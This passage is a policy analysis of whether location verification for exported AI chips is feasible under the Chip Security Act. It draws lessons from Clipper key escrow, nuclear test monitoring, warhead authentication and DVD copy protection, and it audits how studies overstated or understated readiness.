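Lawmakers could have settled much of this with more precise questions. They could have asked Nvidia to state in writing which chip models it could locate within 180 days, how precisely, and with what rate of false alarms. They could also have asked whether the answers would change if the chip's owner controlled the server and spent $1 million trying to deceive the location check. Independent engineers could then have tested Nvidia's answers.

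### Ways to get better information

Someone will eventually have to judge feasibility even if Congress avoids the question. A July 2025 draft of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee, would have required location techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Under that wording, the Commerce Department would have to decide what was feasible, using information held mainly by the companies it regulates.

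A company could disclose its designs to researchers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could then examine how a chip stores its signing key, for example, instead of relying on an employee's assurance. But the company would choose what to show, and readers would have to trust a conclusion they could not check. The agreement should at least let the researchers report that the company withheld something they needed, much as METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions.

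Government engineers can handle secret information and have no product to sell. The bill would give them a role in its second phase, when the Departments of Commerce and Defense would assess further mechanisms, such as protection against tampering. CSIS reports that the government could require these mechanisms within two years. The departments' staff would need enough expertise to recognize a misleading answer. Former staffers told Semafor that Nvidia had counted on most congressional aides lacking the technical background to challenge it. One said that a committee had spent six months correcting what the company had told other offices.

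Lawmakers can also question company officials under oath, which makes lying riskier but does not ensure that the witness knows the answer. In December 2026, four lawmakers questioned Nvidia's general counsel under oath in a nine-and-a-half-hour interview, mainly about export compliance. One of them, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the lawyer's answers contradicted the chief executive's "in a number of places", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. The session was closed, so outsiders cannot compare the answers. On technical feasibility, lawmakers would probably learn more from the engineers who maintain the firmware, or from internal test reports written before the dispute began.

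Independent testing depends less on anyone's honesty. A laboratory could buy chips, move some of them without telling the manufacturer, and record how often the location software reported the wrong country while a hired team tried to deceive it. However, it could not buy chips that were still being designed.

Researchers can easily publish dissent by printing every expert's estimate without names, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest. In the example above, readers would then see the ten-year answer that the median hides. However, anonymity offers limited protection in a small field, because an objection based on details of one chip could identify the engineer who raised it. Some experts will therefore keep their doubts to themselves, so experts may have disagreed even when a study reports no dissent.

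## Learning from past disputes over technical enforcement

Researchers can compare what experts predicted in past disputes over technical enforcement with what happened. Four of these disputes were about government access to encrypted phone calls, the detection of nuclear tests, the identification of warheads and copy protection on DVDs.

### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Under this system, known as key escrow, two agencies would each hold part of every chip's secret key. Each encrypted call would start with an access field, a block of data that the agencies could use to recover that call's key. The plan assumed that criminals would use the chip, that they could not disable the access field and that nobody would steal the stored keys.

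In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze describes testing the second assumption in 1994, when he worked for AT&T. Using a related device from the National Security Agency, he found that a user could keep the strong encryption but make the access field useless to the government.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released that June, did not dispute the result but pointed out that the technique exposed nobody's messages and could add 28 minutes to the start of a call. Government researchers had known that determined users could defeat the access field, and NIST still considered the design objective met. It added that anyone avoiding a wiretap would more likely use a different device or a second layer of encryption. That argument weakened the case for Clipper more than the flaw did, because it would apply even to a perfectly built chip.

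In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues assessed the government's requirements rather than a particular design. Officials wanted to obtain keys secretly, within two hours, at any time of day and for almost all encrypted data. Any such system would have to keep highly sensitive secret keys constantly available. The researchers concluded that building one securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". A new design could not change this conclusion unless officials also relaxed their requirements.

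Many of the same experts examined newer demands for "exceptional access" to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) called the proposals "unworkable in practice". Companies would have to keep keys that they now delete immediately after use, their software would become more complex, and the stored keys would attract attackers. Governments would also have to agree on which countries could have access. The researchers complained that officials had not stated their requirements precisely enough for a full analysis. Because the two groups overlapped, the second report is not independent confirmation of the first. The US government also gave up on key escrow before deploying it widely, so the verdict is still a well-argued prediction.

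Technical flaws were only part of the reason the government abandoned key escrow in 2000. According to the 2015 report, other reasons included pressure from industry and resistance from the European Union. Blaze thinks that Clipper would have failed even with a sound access field, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T made the only full product, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000.

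The warnings about what would happen without key escrow were also wrong. In 1992, an FBI unit predicted that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The 2010 figures may understate the problem, because police may not request a wiretap they expect to fail.

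### Whether chip location rules would repeat Clipper

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites Clipper as a warning against the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips. It argues that attackers could exploit the location mechanism to find chips in sensitive government systems, or even disable them. The 1994 flaw in Clipper let users keep the government out, but the Center misdescribes it as having allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor.

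The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they need no new hardware, they cannot read a customer's data, and companies would run them openly instead of relying on secret government algorithms. The second difference is the most important, because someone who broke into a location-checking server might learn where the chips were, which could be harmful, but would not gain access to anything stored on them.

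The other two differences are less reassuring. Software can have serious flaws too, and the 1997 experts' objections applied whether or not key escrow used special hardware. Company control would protect customers only as long as the rules stayed the same, and the Senate bill would also require officials to study ways to alter how smuggled chips work.

Clipper is a closer precedent for renewable chip licenses. As in key escrow, the license issuer would need to keep a highly sensitive key constantly available for years, in this case for signing licenses. Anyone who stole the key could license smuggled chips. It would not reveal anyone's data, so the comparison supports the warning about central keys but not the one about surveillance.

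### Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes

In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because their seismic waves resemble an earthquake's. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

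The experts recommended a network of roughly 170 posts, based on a British proposal with a claimed identification rate of 90% for events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would investigate the 20 to 100 events a year that remained unidentified. As Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, of 1.7 kilotons.

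New American tests that October produced weaker signals than expected. In December, US officials learned that the claims about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. They considered exempting smaller tests, improving the network or inspecting more events. A US Air Force seismologist then estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero. The correction was therefore less accurate than the original estimate, partly because it also relied on very few tests.

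The choice of threshold caused another problem. In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Its experts related magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, by the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log₁₀ Y,

so the limit corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 meant about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the geology was different. The same limit would have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness as a proxy for capability.

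Estimates of how well a nuclear test could be hidden were also uncertain. In 1959, Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal up to 300 times. A government panel thought about ten times was more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the idea but gave a factor below 300. The United States then planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton nuclear test, expecting construction to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965, it had spent more than that without starting construction. Evasion was possible in principle but harder than the calculations had suggested.

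| Period | Monitoring capability | Seismic network | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Identification claimed down to 5 kilotons | About 170 posts proposed | Experts agree on a system |
| 1959 to 1960 | Estimate worsens to about 20 kilotons | Proposed network not built | United States proposes exempting smaller tests |
| 1963 | Widely considered inadequate underground | New stations being installed | Treaty leaves underground tests legal |
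| Late 1960s | Reaches the level the United States wanted in 1963 | Standard network of about 125 stations | Underground tests continue |
| 1996 | Detection expected to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America | Treaty provides for 170 stations | States agree on a comprehensive ban |

Seismic monitoring improved quickly once governments paid for research. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support, and the panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improvements. Political agreement came more slowly. In early 1963, Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Over the next three decades, states conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, which provided much of the evidence that a ban could have been monitored.

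From 1984, scientists from many countries held three large trials of exchanging seismic data, and the last became the basis for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US National Academies concluded in 2002 that the network could identify explosions down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across much of the Northern Hemisphere. They also judged that a state could not be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even with careful evasion. Their 2012 report found that monitoring had improved further, and by 2023 the network had detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and it was still not in force when Mauricio Baker (2023) reviewed the record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

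The history of nuclear test monitoring is a reason not to treat an early finding of infeasibility as permanent. It is weaker evidence that AI monitoring will improve as much. Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders without the tester's consent, while a training run sends out no comparable signal. The explosions seismologists had to detect also changed fairly little, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

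### Authenticating warheads without revealing their design

An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but detailed measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the light is correct, and the owner has to trust that the equipment reveals nothing else.

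The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment for verifying nuclear disarmament from 1996 to 2002 but never used it under a treaty. Britain and Norway began a similar joint project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, inspectors used a prototype on a mock warhead containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, concentrated on giving inspectors access to a sensitive site. These projects showed that parties can design equipment together, but the exercises did not test whether it would withstand a state's attempts to cheat.

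New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used a simpler method. Baker describes how the inspected side put a soft cover over the objects on a missile so inspectors could count them without seeing their technical details. This worked because the treaty limited the number of objects and did not require inspectors to prove what was inside each one.

The same choice arises with AI. Counting chips is like counting covered warheads, while replaying secret training data on a computer that reports only "pass" or "fail" is like using an information barrier. The computer would be harder to trust than a warhead information barrier because it would have to run complex, changing software instead of one fixed measurement. Given how long the warhead projects took, five years seems ambitious for developing AI equipment that both sides trust. However, no pending treaty required the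 warhead equipment, so those timelines may reflect weak demand as much as difficult engineering.

### Copy protection on DVDs

From the late 1990s, film studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Player manufacturers received secret keys and had to follow rules against copying. The protection depended on no one extracting a key or working out how the system functioned, even with millions of players in customers' hands.

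In 1999, programmers released DeCSS, free software that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Customers could download it instead of working out how to break the protection themselves. Studios could leave a compromised key off new discs, but nobody could change the discs already sold. In 2000, a US court ordered a magazine to stop distributing DeCSS, but other copies stayed online.

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the encryption used on DVDs, failed to prevent copying, but its licensing rules still influenced companies that wanted to sell players legally, and DVDs remained a successful product. A mechanism can therefore restrain companies even after individuals have broken it. That might be enough for a commercial licensing rule, but not for a treaty that one secret violation could defeat.

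The comparison with AI chips is strongest for attacks that work on every chip once someone discovers them. Model weights are more like films, because one theft can produce unlimited copies.

### Baker's case for learning from nuclear verification

Baker asks whether verifying AI treaties would be harder than the verification challenges states have already managed. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and the study covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialized chips. The main challenges he expects are secrecy, cost, and legal and cultural barriers, and he finds nuclear agreements that succeeded despite similar or worse ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so disclosing the location of data centers need not be an unprecedented sacrifice.

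Baker attaches two conditions. Researchers would first have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips. States would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with enough legal authority to expand it later. The first condition covers much of what feasibility studies are meant to establish, so the nuclear precedent cannot show that it will be met. The comparison also considers each challenge separately, so different nuclear agreements may have overcome each one without any agreement facing all of them.

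The second condition has better historical support, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. In the early 1970s, the IAEA began applying agreements designed to check declared nuclear facilities. Iraq nearly built a weapon using secret facilities, some next to buildings that inspectors visited, and other governments discovered the full program only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then negotiated stronger powers for the IAEA, which began using them in the late 1990s. An AI treaty might not have 25 years to correct a similar gap.

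Baker reports that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. There have also been very few known serious attempts to cheat. If inspectors had detected three out of three independent attempts, the true chance of missing an attempt could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Any undiscovered violations would also be missing from the record.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection, that no method comparable to nuclear inspection can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. The lack of such a method for AI is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it matters less for the agreements Baker considers, because inspectors can count chips without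 predicting what a model will do.

### What the cases can predict

| | Key escrow | Test-ban monitoring | Warhead authentication | DVD protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the equipment? | The person police want to monitor | Many states, with shared data | The inspected state, under joint controls | The customer |
| Can one break spread? | Yes, if others copy the technique | No, each test has to be hidden | Yes, if devices share a flaw | Yes, as free software |
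| Do traces remain? | Police notice when decryption fails | Seismic waves and sometimes radioactive particles | Depends on seals and inspections | Rarely |
| What most affected the outcome? | Cost and opposition | Disputes over inspections and ratification | No treaty required the equipment | The software break, partly offset by licensing and law |

Researchers broke Clipper's access field about a year after the government announced the chip, and CSS lasted only a few years. In both cases, the attacker held the device and could share a successful attack. Test-ban monitoring, in which the violator controlled neither the whole network nor the evidence, became more reliable over time. These cases suggest that knowing whether people hold the device, can share a successful attack, and control the evidence can help predict whether they will evade a mechanism.

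Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. Three yes-or-no features have eight possible combinations, and Clipper and DVDs match on two of the three. The selection also favors famous disputes over mechanisms that worked without attracting much attention. Payment cards have remained useful even though customers hold them and criminals attack them. This is partly because banks can monitor transactions and cancel a card. Including payment cards would make the customer's possession of the device look less decisive.

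The three features are also of little use for predicting adoption. Even without Blaze's discovery, Clipper would have faced the same competition from cheap software, and states took decades to agree on a test ban after monitoring had reached the level the United States once wanted. Researchers citing a precedent should state whether they are predicting evasion or political acceptance, and check whether the proposed design shares the features that mattered. A location check with a separate key in every chip shares the first feature with DVD protection, but it would share the second only if a single flaw exposed all the keys.

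## Checking a study for overstated or understated readiness

A study overstates readiness if its verdict is stronger than its evidence for the intended use, and understates it if the verdict is weaker. The intended use matters because software that helps a company keep track of its own chips may be ready for that purpose but useless against smugglers.

Overstatement usually comes from one of five mistakes:

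- taking a component for a system, such as treating the H100's debugging counters as a meter for training compute
- taking a cooperative test for a hostile one, such as relying on workload classifiers that nobody has tried to fool
- presenting a best case as an estimate, such as a lead time that assumes emergency political support
- repeating a verdict without its conditions
- setting a deadline before anyone has estimated the engineering work

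### How the claim about chip location changed

The executive summary of IAPS's 2024 paper on locating chips already omits two caveats from the body and describes the method as difficult to "spoof". In the body, IAPS acknowledges that location features are "likely to be circumventable by motivated and sophisticated adversaries" and that several questions remain open before such a system is "viable".

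Later writers made a similar claim with fewer conditions, though they may not have relied on IAPS. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* has the heading "Location Verification Is Proven Technology". The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

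| Source | Wording | Conditions kept | Conditions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, full paper | "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" | Software only; "near future"; capable adversaries could evade it; open questions | None |
| IAPS, web summary | The same | Software only; "near future" | Evasion; details of the open questions |
| Ansari | "both feasible and relatively cheap" | Software only; "near future" | "Seems"; evasion at scale becomes a "theoretical concern" |
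| CAIS Action Fund | "Proven Technology" | Software; inspections as an alternative | Evasion; open questions |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 version | Location verification within 180 days | Choice of method | What to do if owners falsify the result |

Ansari's phrase "theoretical concern" is fair for a check that only rules out a chip being in a given country, because the check already assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, and a private fiber line can't exceed that. The phrase is too reassuring for checks that try to locate a chip more precisely. IAPS thought determined adversaries could rent private lines without much difficulty and use them to shift a chip's estimated position.

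The cost estimate also rose. IAPS estimated that a whole location system would cost under $1 million for several years. CSIS estimates under $1 million for the firmware update alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. That is $25,000 per server per year, about 4 to 12 times the running cost that IAPS assumed. Quoting only the CSIS firmware figure leaves out most of the cost.

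The CAIS Action Fund also overstated Nvidia's admission that location software was "technically feasible to develop". By the end of the same page, the Fund was claiming that "industry concedes feasibility", although the industry's trade association had not conceded this.

Congress later restored some conditions. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year instead of 180 days and requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the president signed that version on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), companies could also count existing security practices as compliance, and the department could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

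These changes make the deadline easier to meet but the result less informative. For example, Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. An owner who knew the schedule might be able to hide a violation before the inspectors arrived.

### How critics understate readiness

According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations wanted location technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. No new mechanism could meet that condition. Large trials would still help measure false alarms, and a government could run them in stages while relying on the location checks only for low-risk decisions.

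Critics also apply objections to the wrong mechanism. According to CSIS, they argue that six months is too short because major design and manufacturing changes take two to three years. That is a good objection to a rule requiring new circuits, but not to one that companies can satisfy with software or site inspections. They also warn that owners could fool location checks with VPNs, which disguise a computer's internet address. A VPN can defeat a check that relies on internet addresses, but if the check times the chip's reply to a landmark, a VPN only adds delay and makes the chip look farther away.

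Companies that would pay for a measure have a reason to emphasize its cost, though they may also know that cost best. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon describes a 2020 analysis of embedding location tracking, in which the secure rooms needed for final programming and testing would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 one. That increase is a serious objection for cheap chips, but an extra $3 would add only 0.01% to the cost of an AI chip, assuming the chip costs $30,000.

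A study can also understate readiness by demanding perfect protection against tampering where one successful attack would do limited harm. IAPS argues in its later study of verification methods that a mechanism is useful if it makes evasion more costly, "even if it is not impossible to evade".

### Scoring old verdicts

IAPS was right that location checks could run as software on existing chips. Nvidia made its software generally available 25 months after the paper, and by the end of November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 chips. IAPS had said only "near future", so nobody can judge whether this was on time. The forecast that such software would deter smuggling has not yet been scored.

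According to Transformer, IAPS also estimates that implementation could take as little as six months. Nvidia took about five months to go from public announcement to general release, but it had already built a working version before the announcement, so this does not confirm the estimate.

A verdict can also become outdated when conditions change. In December 2025, Jacobs judged that Nvidia's software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. That was reasonable at the time, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use the software.

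Brundage and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that moderate-assurance audits (AAL-2) would be achievable by the middle of the year. In October, Anthropic gave METR employees access broadly comparable to that of an AAL-2 audit. Either the prediction was a few months too optimistic, or auditors were able to do such audits by mid-year but had to wait for a company to let them.

In the early 1960s, the United States planned to build an underground cavity for a nuclear test within a year, but the plan failed. Although the physics was sound, officials were wrong about both the time and the cost.

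Other estimates are hard to check because they give no starting date. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardened chip security. Counted from publication, the earliest completion date was July 2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as lacking a working prototype. But this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong if the firms had not begun the work.

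### Whether the authors engage with engineering

The authorship and content of six main studies that assess or design hardware mechanisms do not support Ansari's complaint that nearly all writers on the subject are policy specialists who neglect technical detail.

Three of the six papers come from policy organizations: IAPS, CNAS and RAND. The IAPS paper still identifies the security processors that could answer location checks, and RAND's hardware report describes how Nvidia fixes secret keys in its chips during manufacture. The other three are Petrie's off-switch design, the flexHEG report and the 2024 workshop paper. Petrie's design specifies about 9,000 logic gates per security block. Two of the flexHEG report's four authors came from a government research funder, and six of the workshop paper's ten were university academics.

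Ansari relies on several of these studies for technical detail, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. The studies' more serious gap is a lack of testing. The IAPS researchers understood the engineering but did not test their method on a chip.

### The costs of being wrong

Ansari warns that policies that ignore adversaries can "create a false sense of security" and delay better alternatives. Location checks could have this effect because their supporters promise that verification will allow more exports. If the checks failed, smugglers might divert more chips than if the government had never relied on the checks. Lawmakers would also have used political effort they might not be able to repeat.

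Failing to build a usable tool also does harm, but estimates of that harm vary widely. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors moving through regional trade routes from 2022 to 2025. The investigation also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. These figures measure different things, and none shows how many diversions a location check would have prevented.

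Interests can lead a study to overstate or understate readiness. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, for example, is by ASF and GeoComply, and GeoComply sells location technology.

The evidence a government needs depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose it could use the same location check either as an extra precaution for exports it would allow anyway or as its reason for allowing exports to a riskier country. The table gives invented losses.

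| | Government relies on the check | Government leaves it unbuilt |
|---|---|---|
| The check works | No loss | Extra precaution: $90 million; new exports: $100 million |
| The check fails | Extra precaution: $10 million; new exports: $900 million | No loss |

If p is the probability that the check works, F the loss from relying on a check that fails and U the loss from leaving a working one unbuilt, relying on it is better when

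p > F ÷ (F + U).

The government should therefore use the check as an extra precaution if p is above 10%, but allow the new exports only if p is above 90%. Evidence that puts p at 60% would justify the first use but not the second. The real gap may be wider, because the new exports could attract more determined smugglers, which would reduce p.

On the same figures, further testing is worth at most the expected loss it could prevent. At 60%, using the check as an extra precaution has an expected loss of $4 million (0.4 × $10 million). For the new exports, the better choice is to wait, which has an expected loss of $60 million (0.6 × $100 million). A $20 million test could therefore be worthwhile before allowing the new exports, but not if the check were only an extra precaution.

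### An audit of the IAPS paper

Readers can use these ten questions to look for both errors. The answers apply them to the IAPS paper as published in 2024.

| Question | Answer for the IAPS paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim, and for what use? | Timed messages can help show that a chip is not in a restricted country; locating any chip precisely is a harder problem | Clear |
| 2. Who is the adversary? | Three classes, from companies that fear discovery to indifferent states, but the main finding mentions none | Partly clear |
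| 3. Does the evidence cover the whole system? | It covers timing in detail, but leaves much of the cryptography to future work | No |
| 4. What did anyone test, and did anyone attack it? | The authors used real message delays between data centers, but tested no AI chip; they cite attacks on similar methods | Weak evidence |
| 5. What are the error rates? | Honest chips might fail in more than 50% of cases at the strictest speed limit; the paper gives no sample size and no rate for the looser limit | Incomplete |
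| 6. What supports the time and cost? | "Near future" has no date; the server costs are "extremely tentative" | Weak evidence |
| 7. What else has to exist? | Protected keys, a firmware update and a secure server network | Listed, but missing from the main finding |
| 8. Who would run it, and who must agree? | Possibly chip makers or a government agency; legal questions remain open | Unresolved |
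| 9. Who checked it, and what were their interests? | The authors thank nine people, including designers of related mechanisms, but record no disagreements | Hard to judge |
| 10. What result would refute the verdict? | The paper specifies none | Missing |

The answers support a narrower conclusion than the paper's main finding. Software could probably confirm that many chips are outside restricted countries and deter companies that fear discovery, but the paper does not establish that it would catch capable smugglers. IAPS could have made others less likely to overstate the finding later by specifying the adversary in it.

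A critic could also use the paper to understate readiness by quoting the 50% failure rate as if it applied to every version of the method. But a regulator concerned mainly with ordinary companies could use the looser limit for fiber.
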